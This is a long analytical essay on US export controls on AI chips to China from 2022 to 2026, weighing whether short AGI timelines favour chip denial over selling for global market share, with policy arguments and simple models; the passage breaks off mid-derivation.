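# Does expecting AGI soon favour denying China chips over winning global market share?

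## Chip denial, global market share and the question of timing

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the export to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Americans disagree about how far the restrictions should go. Supporters of chip denial want to keep China from buying the chips, using them remotely or acquiring the tools to make them. Supporters of a market-share strategy want as much of the world as possible to use American chips, models and applications, and many of them include China in that goal. People tend to favour denial if they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years, and sales if they doubt it will come that soon.

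### Chips, compute and AGI

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once, mostly multiplying and adding long tables of numbers. AI developers need these chips both to train models and to run them. A model consists of billions of numerical settings, called weights, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. Running the model also takes calculation, because every request has to pass through the weights, so a company with a popular model keeps needing chips long after training ends. The processing power that chips supply is called compute. A country short of compute may train weaker models, or train good ones but be unable to serve many users with them.

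The American company Nvidia dominates the market. Its H100 and H200 chips belong to the Hopper generation, and the faster B300 belongs to the next, Blackwell. The rules below set their thresholds in "total processing performance", or TPP, which American regulators use to compare chips. TPP multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs roughly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

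AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and short timelines are the belief that it will probably arrive within about five years. Much of the writing on chips instead discusses superintelligence, which is a stronger term. *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, defines it as computer models that substantially surpass humans in all cognitive tasks. The difference matters for policy because a machine as good as a skilled engineer might not give its owner the same advantages as one far better than every engineer. A forecast of AGI is therefore not enough to support an argument that depends on superintelligence.

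American officials use "superintelligence", a stronger term than AGI, very broadly. It is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. The Commerce Department's newest chip regulation even classes software that recommends products to online shoppers as an "SI tool", SI being short for super intelligence. So the term's use in an official document is not evidence that the author expects AGI soon.

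### Selling, renting and exporting to everyone else

"Selling chips to China" is often shorthand for several decisions that a government can make separately. It can allow or forbid American companies to ship chips to buyers in China. It can let Chinese companies rent the same chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, where the hardware stays and only the work and the results cross the border. And it can make it easy or hard for buyers in third countries to get American chips and models when no Chinese customer is involved.

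Selling chips to China gives it more lasting access to computing power than renting them out does. Chips in a Chinese data centre are beyond the practical reach of American regulators for as long as the chips work, whereas rented access ends when the operator stops providing it. Some Southeast Asian operators wrote clauses into their contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American rules changed, according to a Wall Street Journal report that also ran in Mint as *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The difference is smaller for training, because a Chinese company that trains a model in Malaysia can send the weights home as a file and keep them after the lease ends.

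American law for several years treated selling chips to Chinese companies very differently from renting them access to chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), regulators in October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but the rule did not expressly cover delivering the chips' compute to such an entity as a service. Companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI compute and smuggling another 22%, according to figures carried by Mint. These estimates should be read with wide margins of error because the trades are partly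 hidden. If they are even roughly right, a ban on sales that ignored renting and smuggling would not have affected close to half of China's supply.

Chip exports to third countries are a separate political issue from exports to China. In comments filed with the government, the Semiconductor Industry Association criticized a proposed worldwide licensing system for setting country-by-country quotas on mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA, 2025). Someone could fully agree with that objection and still want to keep all advanced chips out of China.

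### American chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rules on October 7, 2022. They created new control categories for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and restricted the supply of chipmaking equipment. The official reasons were military. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which updated the rules, cited weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, and stated that China wanted AI models in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Brookings cites a different explanation from Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*. He says the "real cause" was a conclusion at the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI, at a time when many experts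 thought that progress came reliably from more data, larger models and more compute. Neither reason depends on when AGI will arrive.

The October 2023 update closed gaps in the first rules, which had depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia had made versions for China with that speed reduced, so BIS replaced the test with one of performance density, meaning processing performance for a given area of silicon. *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, explains that BIS also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through intermediaries. In December 2024 BIS added 24 categories of manufacturing equipment, three types of software tools and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on, and put 140 more Chinese entities on its restricted list.

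In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the most ambitious and shortest-lived of the rules, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (usually called the diffusion rule). It would have sorted the world into tiers with different licence terms, and it placed a new control on the weights of certain advanced models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for another eighteen months, although accounts of the period often call the announcement a repeal. During that time companies had to guess which parts of the rule still reflected the government's view.

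The largest step towards selling came on December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse such applications with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. The ceiling is a TPP of 21,000, according to JD Supra, which allows the H200 and AMD's rival MI325X. Sales of Blackwell chips to China were still not allowed.

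The change came with several conditions. Exports to China may not exceed 50% of the amount sold to customers in the United States. The exporter must show that the sales will not reduce the supply available to American customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. The US government collects its 25% payment indirectly, through an import duty. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. The chips must therefore enter the United States first, where they can incur the 25% duty that President Trump imposed on certain semiconductors from January 15, 2026. National Law Review warned importers to expect this duty on chips bound for China. Some commentators regard the arrangement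 as an illegal sale of licences.

So far the opening has been small. Nvidia received licences for modest quantities, but it could not complete all the permitted sales because China imposed its own limits. Outlook India, citing the company's filing, reported that shipments under the programme made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026. That share is hard to reconcile with claims that the H200 decision has flooded China with American chips or reopened the Chinese market to Nvidia.

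### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The latest major change deals with renting computing power. Commerce announced it on November 15, 2026, and it took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, which is binding while the public has 60 days to comment. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop anyone from getting round existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. On December 1, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) still described the rule as current.

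Its central provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this threshold to about 750 H100s or H200s, which is consistent with the TPP figure above. Leading developers train on clusters many times that size, so the rule covers ordinary commercial leases as well as giant training runs. Operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between linked data centres, because these count as one.

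The licence requirement also applies if a Singaporean company rents the chips but trains models on them for a Chinese one. A supplier must find out who owns or controls the data centre's customers, and if the data centre will not provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. BIS will review applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so a more lenient official could make the requirement fairly permissive. The rule has one large exemption, for systems that only recommend products, services or content to users. It is unclear how this will work for Alibaba or ByteDance, which build advanced models alongside their shops and video feeds.

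Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most places to pass chips on, but exempts US-headquartered recipients that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight also list a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for entities the government has approved in advance. The rule also removes most of the diffusion rule from the regulations.

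Its legal basis is less secure than its reach suggests. BIS now maintains that the "for an entity" wording of 2023 has always covered some remote access, for example where a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre's compute. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised that providing computational capacity was a service outside its regulations. The bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. A court might question why it wanted a power that it now says it already had. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not acted on it by mid-November.

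Enforcement is also uncertain. Only eight American export-control officers worked abroad in 2025, and the government expects to have 20 by the end of 2026. Mint describes a smuggling indictment alleging that an officer who came to inspect servers in a Southeast Asian warehouse saw dummies with stickers peeled from the real machines. Some people in the industry expect the new rule to push small operators with only Chinese customers into smuggling their chips to China outright. Miller thinks even half-hearted enforcement would make the rule "a pretty big shift".

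### How far the two policies really conflict

A government can deny chips to China and still promote their sale to India. The November announcement combines the protection of sensitive technology with "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) likewise describes the rule as letting data centres in allied countries keep using American chips, while requiring a licence for large-scale service to companies from the restricted countries.

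While chips are scarce, denial may even help American firms in the short run, because chips withheld from Chinese customers can go to others. Investors have put more than $30 billion into data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours, much of it to serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. If those tenants have to leave, American companies are the most likely replacements, and Mint reports that operators may cut prices to attract them. Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027.

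The remaining conflict is mostly about China itself. Brookings calls it the world's biggest chip market, and sales to countries such as Brazil can't make up for its loss if the aim is for Chinese developers, too, to build on American hardware. The official case for the H200 decision rested on that aim. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, argued in the January announcement by BIS (2026) that controlled sales to China "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this view, selling to a Chinese customer brings in revenue and takes business from a Chinese chipmaker. Supporters of denial see the same customer as a competitor collecting the scarcest input to advanced AI. Licence conditions can't remove that disagreement, though a limit on chip quantity or quality can offer a compromise.

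Enforcing chip controls on China also affects sales to third countries. To keep chips from China, the United States has to ask Malaysian and Brazilian buyers who their customers are, and some of them will find the questions slow, costly or insulting. The harder Washington works to prevent leaks, the less attractive its chips become to buyers who never meant to leak any. The diffusion rule was a far-reaching attempt to prevent leaks, and industry and allied governments protested. The November rule is less demanding because it targets particular customers and a handful of destinations, but it still creates paperwork and erodes goodwill. These problems are much smaller than the choice presented in slogans, between arming a rival and abandoning the world's markets.

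### What a date would have to settle

Very little of the recent fighting over these rules was about when AGI will arrive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wanted a tougher November rule than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did. Asked about the split, President Trump described one side as not wanting to "insult China" and the other as ready to get "down and dirty", according to the Los Angeles Times. Diplomacy, a spy scandal at Nvidia and the timing of a summit all affected the outcome.

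Outside government, arguments about chip controls depend more on when AGI is expected. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and his co-author Tal Feldman asked in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 whether AI progress would accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau for a long time. They recommended tighter controls on every layer of the chip supply chain if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy quickly, and China is racing at full speed. Brookings, which reports their argument, agreed that policy should depend on the forecast, but favoured looser controls because it judged that progress had hit a wall. Later models have made that judgement, which dates from February 2026, out of date, but this does not undermine the link between forecast and policy.

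The link between AGI timing and chip policy is weaker than either side suggests. Brookings grants that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence was close, but only under other conditions. Reaching superintelligence had to require the very best chips, and only the United States could have them. Controls had to delay China by a few years, and getting there first had to bring a permanent and decisive advantage. If any of these conditions fails, an early date no longer justifies a blockade. The argument for loosening controls also depends on other claims, including that Chinese firms manage well without American chips and that Chinese chips will fill whatever gap the Americans leave. A late date does not establish those claims. The military reasons that BIS gave for controls in 2022 and 2023 would still apply even if AGI never came.

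For each year *t* in which AGI might arrive, let Δ(*t*) be the value of denying chips to China minus the value of selling them, by whatever standard one judges, and let *p*(*t*) be the probability that AGI arrives in that year. Leaving aside the chance that AGI never arrives, denial is the better policy if the sum of *p*(*t*) × Δ(*t*) over all the years is greater than zero. Someone with short timelines believes that most of the probability lies within about five years, but this belief does not determine Δ. Two people can agree that AGI will arrive in 2029 and still disagree about whether Δ(2029) is positive, because one thinks that denying chips today will slow Chinese AI before then and the other thinks that it will not. If Δ were the same in every year, the arrival date would not affect the choice.

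So a belief about when AGI will arrive can rank the two policies only when combined with premises about what effects chips have, how quickly they have them and how much reaching AGI first is worth. Some of those premises might make an early date a reason to sell. Exports to third countries can continue under either policy, so the choice is not between China and the rest of the world. The question is whether short timelines, combined with premises that hold up against the evidence, make it better for the United States to refuse China both the sale and the rental of advanced chips than to allow them.

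## The argument from short timelines to chip denial

Written out in full, the argument from short timelines to chip denial has six premises:

1. AGI will probably arrive within a few years.
2. The country that has it first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. If the United States does nothing, Chinese labs could be first or close behind.
4. Compute is what limits those labs.
5. American controls can reduce their compute in time to matter.
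6. The gain is worth more than the costs, including lost sales, Chinese retaliation and any damage to AI safety.

Anyone who accepts all six should want to deny China advanced chips. Only the first is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The fifth also depends on that date because of the words "in time", but here an early arrival weakens the case for denial, since controls would have less time to work.

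### Where the argument can break

Some people don't think reaching AGI first matters much. Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, doubting in 2025 that it matters "who gets there first". Nvidia sells chips, so Huang has a commercial interest in this view, but others share it. Center for AI Policy's *There’s Nothing Hypothetical About Genius-Level AI* (2024) criticises Paul Triolo, a business strategist, for calling the supposed edge from reaching AGI first a "weird obsession". If Huang and Triolo are right, then even if AGI arrives in 2027, denying China chips would give only a head start in a technology that every large country ends up with.

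China may also not be trying to reach AGI first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* observes that the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main plan for AI, never mentions AGI, and argues that a state seriously pursuing AGI would have centralised its compute. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a national computing network that China launched in 2022 as an effort to do that. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said that they want to build AGI. Even without a national plan to win, a company can follow close behind by copying what works. Doubts about Beijing's intentions therefore weaken the third premise but do not refute it. If Chinese labs were far behind and certain to stay there, America would not need to deny them chips to keep its lead.

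Either premise about compute could be false even if the other is true. If the main shortage were electricity or skilled people, China could lose some chips without falling much further behind. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith acknowledges China's strengths in energy and engineering but calls compute the likely decisive factor. Even if he is right, the controls might not take effect soon enough. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* warns that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further, but the argument depends only on delaying China.

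CSIS argues that in the near term China can build clusters as large as the leading American ones by combining smuggled chips, weakened chips made for the Chinese market and chips it makes itself. It expects this approach to stop working around 2030, when a single model will need millions of chips. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and accepts this analysis has little reason to think that chip controls will matter by then.

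David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, has put China only three to six months behind in the AI race and warned that losing would cost America its place as the leading country, yet he wanted Nvidia to be free to sell China all but its latest chips. Woodhouse thinks these positions conflict, but they are compatible if Sacks thinks denying China chips would backfire. Transformer reports that he does, and that he would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than give China a reason to build its own.

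### Certainty and probability

Together, the six premises entail the conclusion more or less by construction, because the sixth is a judgement about which considerations outweigh the others. The first premise, that AGI will arrive within five years, entails nothing about chips by itself. Hardly anyone is certain of all six, and modest doubts about several premises can make it unlikely that all of them are true. If someone is sure of the first and gives each of the other five an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

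That person might still be right to support denial. A one-in-three chance of preventing a permanent disadvantage could justify an expensive policy. If AGI arrives in year *t*, the value of denying chips rather than selling them, which the previous section called Δ(*t*), is roughly

Δ(*t*) = *q*(*t*) × *V*(*t*) − *C*(*t*)

where *q* is the probability that denial turns a close race into a clear American lead, *V* is what that lead is worth and *C* is the cost of the policy. China's position, its need for compute and the reach of the controls all go into *q*. A belief in short timelines raises the case for denial only if Δ is larger for early years than for late ones, and this isn't obvious. If AGI arrived next month, *q* would be close to zero, because the chips that mattered would already be running.

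Short timelines strengthen the case for denial in one way, because export controls would not have to work for long. The newsletter Programmable Mutter made this point in early 2025, though it doubted that AGI was near. It broke the Biden administration's chip plan into five bets, on scaling, AGI, the effectiveness of export controls, the government's capacity to run them, and politics. It was sceptical of the plan, but granted that if a vast technological change was about to happen, the United States could stay ahead for long enough without getting everything right. A leaky control that holds for three years is good enough if it is needed for only three years. But controls also take time to have any effect, so whether short timelines favour denial on balance depends on how quickly a shortage of chips leads to weaker models.

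### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Transformer reports that three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of these ideas in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AGI around 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed Iraq's army, then the world's fourth-largest, in a 100-hour ground war.

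The comparison works only if AI speeds up military research enormously and armies build and field the results at a similar pace. Aschenbrenner imagined a century of progress in less than a decade, which is at least a tenfold acceleration. AGI alone doesn't guarantee that research will speed up that much or that armies will keep up with it.

Aschenbrenner also argued at length for the third premise, that China could compete, but he rejected the fourth. He wrote that chips would not be the binding constraint on the largest training clusters, because China could already manufacture at 7 nanometres, a process older than the one behind the best American chips but, in his view, good enough. He expected electric power to be scarcer, and China builds power stations much faster than the United States does. He most feared theft of American algorithms and weights, and his main remedy was to lock down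 the labs. Although he called the chip controls "a huge deal", a reader who accepted the whole essay would put security first and expect only modest help from chip denial.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, links the forecast to chips much more directly in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He was answering people who thought that DeepSeek's cheap and capable new models had made the controls pointless. He wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that making it would take millions of chips. American companies would certainly have them. If China had them too, the world would be bipolar, and China might then pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If China didn't, only the United States and its allies would have the technology, at least for a while.

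Amodei thought DeepSeek's efficiency did not change this, because companies put whatever they save into training better models. He thought smuggling did not change it much either, because traders can hide $1 billion worth of chips, but $10 billion would be hard to hide and $100 billion harder still.

Amodei supplies the first five premises, though he is cautious about the second, saying only that a temporary lead might become durable because AI can eventually help to make better AI. He barely discusses how denial would reduce sales or provoke retaliation. He also concludes cautiously that if the United States closes loopholes fast enough, it "may be able to" keep millions of chips from China, which would make an American lead more likely. Smuggling would refute this claim only if enough chips got through.

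### Anthropic's *2028*

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the fullest statement of the argument by an AI company. Anthropic published it on May 14, while President Trump was in China and Congress was debating chip controls (The Decoder, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*). The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time Anthropic expects "transformative AI systems" to have arrived. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese labs are a few months behind, and China gains ground by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap, adequate systems abroad.

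Anthropic believes that Chinese labs are close behind American ones today because of their talent, their access to American chips and their distillation of American models. They get the chips through smugglers and foreign data centres, and they distil the models by training their own on the outputs of stronger ones. The company wants the government to block both practices, tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment and promote American AI in the rest of the world. So the paper recommends chip denial for China and a market-share strategy nearly everywhere else.

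Chip denial alone can't account for the whole 12 to 24 months, which also depend on action against distillation. Anthropic does not derive the range, but we can check it roughly. In his 2025 essay, Amodei guessed that training a model of a given ability gets about four times cheaper each year. Suppose the compute needed falls just as fast. If America has *R* times as much compute as China, and China's effective compute (chips and efficiency together) grows by a factor *g* each year, China will reach today's American level after about ln *R* / ln *g* years. Anthropic cites an estimate that *R* would be about 11 under stricter controls. If only efficiency improves, *g* is 4 and the lag is about 21 months. If China also doubles its stock of chips every year, *g* is 8 and the lag is about 14 months.

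Both results fall inside Anthropic's range, so the arithmetic is at least reasonable. But the calculation assumes that Chinese labs learn the same efficiency tricks as fast as American ones, and that the national ratio also holds between each country's best lab. CSIS disputes the second assumption. It argues that China needs only one lab with enough chips and can concentrate its supply there, while American compute is spread over several rivals.

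Anthropic is more restrained than Aschenbrenner about the value of a lead. It predicts a continuing contest, with no finish line after which one side has won, in which more compute yields better algorithms and so extends the lead. Among the drawbacks of denial, it deals mainly with the worry that controls push China to make its own chips, and answers that Beijing's big semiconductor programmes began years before the controls did. It also claims that a large lead would help safety talks. It says almost nothing about lost sales and retaliation, so the sixth premise is the least developed part of the paper.

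Amodei has since given the lead a more modest purpose. On November 30, 2026, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, he called on the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access from there. The November rule, by comparison, requires licences for large-scale remote access. He argued that a secure lead would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully. He also proposed allowing training to be blocked when a model's capabilities outgrow its safeguards, and Anthropic has put off pre-training its own next model from November to January. On this reasoning, even a temporary lead of a year could be worth having if companies used it to be more careful.

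Anthropic has a commercial interest in denying China chips, because it sells access to closed models and Chinese companies compete with it by releasing cheap ones whose weights anyone can download. It doesn't sell chips, so it loses no exports through denial. In a hostile opinion column, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) accuses the company of stoking fear to handicap competitors, and puts its value at its recent stock-market flotation at roughly $1.5 trillion. Nvidia has an equally plain commercial interest in selling chips to China. Such motives matter when outsiders have to take a company's word for a claim, though they aren't evidence that the claim is false. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word, for example, that three Chinese labs used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its models, an accusation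 The Decoder recounts. OpenAI and Google have condemned the same practice.

### Ding's criticism

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, replied to the paper about two weeks later with *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. He compares Anthropic to a church and challenges seven of its assumptions, with mixed success.

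Ding starts by pointing out that the predicted date keeps moving, and jokes that AGI is always two years away. In January 2025 Amodei expected powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, and sixteen months later his company's paper was about 2028. Ding is right to warn against confidence in these dates, but the forecast has slipped less than he suggests, because a paper about 2028 is consistent with powerful AI arriving in 2027.

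Ding's objection is stronger on what happens after AGI arrives. Anthropic asserts that a government could field a new military AI capability within weeks. Ding studied more than ten technologies with very broad uses and found that they took far longer to spread. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's output. China may adopt AI even more slowly, since the share of its businesses that use cloud computing is half the American figure. This counts against Anthropic's fear that China would win on adoption.

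If Ding is right, chip policy should depend on when AI changes national power, which could be ten years away even if AGI arrives in 2028. China would have those ten years to develop its own chips, and the drawbacks of the controls would matter more. Supporters of denial can't answer this objection by defending their forecast of AGI.

Ding's argument isn't conclusive. One reader replied that he hardly considers recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces better AI. Electricity had no comparable way to speed up its own adoption. Some uses of AI also need very little reorganisation. For example, a hacking unit could use a model that finds software flaws almost at once. Ding concedes "some validity" to the worry that Beijing would have had first access if a Chinese lab had built such a model before an American one, but he doubts that AI will help attackers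 more than defenders.

Ding is right to object that Anthropic offers only two futures. Tighter controls should be compared with leaving the controls as they are, but Anthropic's bad scenario also loosens them, so comparing its two scenarios overstates the effect of tightening. Ding's response on distillation is weaker. He mostly questions Anthropic's standing to complain, given its $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, and doesn't settle whether Chinese labs depend on distillation. His article mainly disputes that the advantage would be quick and decisive. It largely leaves the claims about chips unchallenged, and does not dispute that Chinese labs are short of compute.

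### If AGI is distant

The Brookings commentary of February 2026 makes the reverse argument, that chip controls should be looser because superintelligence is distant. This inference is doubtful even if its premise is true, because there may be other reasons for controls, and BIS had military ones.

Later events have also weakened the premise that AI progress has plateaued. Brookings saw only modest gains on some benchmarks and thought the leading models had become hard to tell apart. About six weeks later, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic, which has an interest in the claim, says the model helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

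Independent measurements also show continued progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave about three and a half hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, the most its tasks can reliably measure. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put that model at 167, against 150 for GPT-5 a year earlier, which is about the rate at which the index had been rising since 2024. Steady gains on tests don't show that superintelligence is close, since they are compatible with AGI in 2028 or in 2040, but they count against the plateau that was Brookings' main reason for thinking superintelligence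 remote.

Even if AI progress had plateaued, that would not have been enough to justify selling chips to China. China's army already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, according to Anthropic, and more chips would let it run more of these models whether or not they improved. The commercial half of the Brookings argument is also uncertain, because it depends on American companies keeping the Chinese market if Washington lets them sell. Brookings itself reports that Beijing attached conditions to the imports to protect its drive for self-reliance.

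A better case for loosening controls rests on how long China needs to make good chips of its own. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that controls could give America a strategic advantage if transformative AI is two or three years away. If it is a decade or more away, China may become self-sufficient first, and the controls will have cost American companies revenue while speeding up their replacement by Chinese ones. This argument works even if AI progress doesn't plateau, as long as AGI arrives after Chinese chipmakers catch up and there is some evidence that the controls helped them do so sooner. It is a stronger argument against controls on chips than against controls on chipmaking equipment, which are meant to delay Chinese self-sufficiency.

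## How soon a ban on chip sales affects AI models

Chip denial helps the United States only if it reduces Chinese compute before AGI arrives, or soon enough afterwards to affect what China can do with AGI. A ban on sales affects Chinese models only after a delay, because a new chip has to be installed in a data centre and run for months before it helps to produce a finished model. Limits on renting chips abroad act sooner because those chips are already installed, while limits on chipmaking machines act later because the machines must first be used to make chips.

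### The claim that it is already too late

In 2025 the policy researcher David Manheim argued that chip policy fails whether AI takes off soon or develops gradually. In his view, if AI takes off before about 2028, chip policy is too late because policies on factories and power stations take effect over a decade, and the location of the chips that matter is already settled. If AI develops gradually, the countries that use it most will gain the most, wherever the chips come from. Manheim thought a ban would work mainly like a tax. Chips would still reach whoever could profit from them, through smugglers if necessary, and Chinese companies could rent chips they couldn't buy.

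Peter Wildeford, who works on chip export policy, replied that AGI timelines cover a range of dates. He thought China was unlikely to catch up in chip manufacturing before 2035, so controls could matter if AGI arrived at any point in the ten years before then. He also denied that evasion would make the controls pointless. Sanctions on Russian oil are widely evaded, yet Russia still had to sell its crude for $15 to $20 a barrel less than the Brent benchmark. And if the United States kept ten times as much compute as China, it could run ten times as many AI agents even if the two countries' models were equally good.

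Wildeford's remark about agents is also relevant to timing, because a country that has AGI still needs chips to run it. A shortage that starts some months after AGI arrives would therefore still limit how much work the AGI could do.

Manheim agreed that he had made the distinction too sharply. On the shortest timelines, he still thought it was too late to change who makes chips and arguably too late to change who has them. He preferred international cooperation in that case. If AGI was two to six years away, he thought factories already planned would largely determine who made the chips until about 2029. He expected Chinese investment to overwhelm Western production after 2035. He added that controls have only until AI starts to speed up its own development, so if that happens a year before AGI, they have a year less to work.

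Manheim's original argument mixed policies on making chips with policies on who may buy them. Erich Grunewald, who has researched Chinese chipmaking, separated the two. He thought a policy change in 2025 could start to affect Chinese models in about 2027 if it concerned chip sales, and in about 2030 if it concerned chipmaking equipment.

### From a sale to a trained model

Grunewald estimated that a buyer needs 6 to 12 months to procure and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them, for a total of one to two and a half years. These are informed but rough estimates, and nobody has measured the whole sequence for a Chinese lab.

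Epoch AI estimates in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that chips are installed and running between six weeks and six months after Nvidia records the sale, most likely after about three months. This is shorter than Grunewald's estimate, partly because his includes the time a buyer spends obtaining the chips. Epoch AI was also modelling the data centres that serve OpenAI, and a Chinese company buying through intermediaries may well take longer. Adding Epoch AI's installation time to Grunewald's training time gives a total of roughly eight months to two years.

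A ban affects the service to users as soon as the chips it blocked would have been switched on, because running an existing model requires no new training. Testing can further delay the release of a new model, but a lab can use the model in its own research before release.

Nvidia's sales in late 2023 show how quickly a ban can affect chip sales, the first step in this sequence. The October 2023 rule covered the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had modified for China. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates quarterly sales in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. Sales of the two chips fell from about 66,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2023 to about 23,000 in the fourth, and then stopped. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the new rule, supplied about 21,000 in the first quarter of 2024. Between the third quarter of 2023 and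 the first quarter of 2024, Nvidia's sales of the H100 and H200 roughly doubled, from 260,000 to 550,000. The conversion undervalues the H20 for running models, because the chip has fast memory. But for training, China's lawful supply from Nvidia fell by about two-thirds within a quarter.

The effect on models would have taken longer. DeepSeek released the models that made it famous in January 2025, fifteen months after the October 2023 rule and early in Grunewald's range of 12 to 30 months. It could still have trained them on chips that Chinese companies had bought lawfully before the rule. Those models were therefore weak evidence that the controls had failed, since the controls had not had time to take full effect.

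### How much of the world's compute is new

Chinese companies that can no longer buy chips keep the ones they have, but these soon make up a small part of what a country needs to keep pace. Although a chip can work for years, the world's supply is growing so fast that most AI compute is recent.

Suppose that the compute shipped each year is *g* times what it was the year before, and that nobody ever retires a chip. If this year's shipments are *S*, all shipments to date add up to

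*S* + *S*/*g* + *S*/*g*² + … = *S* / (1 − 1/*g*)

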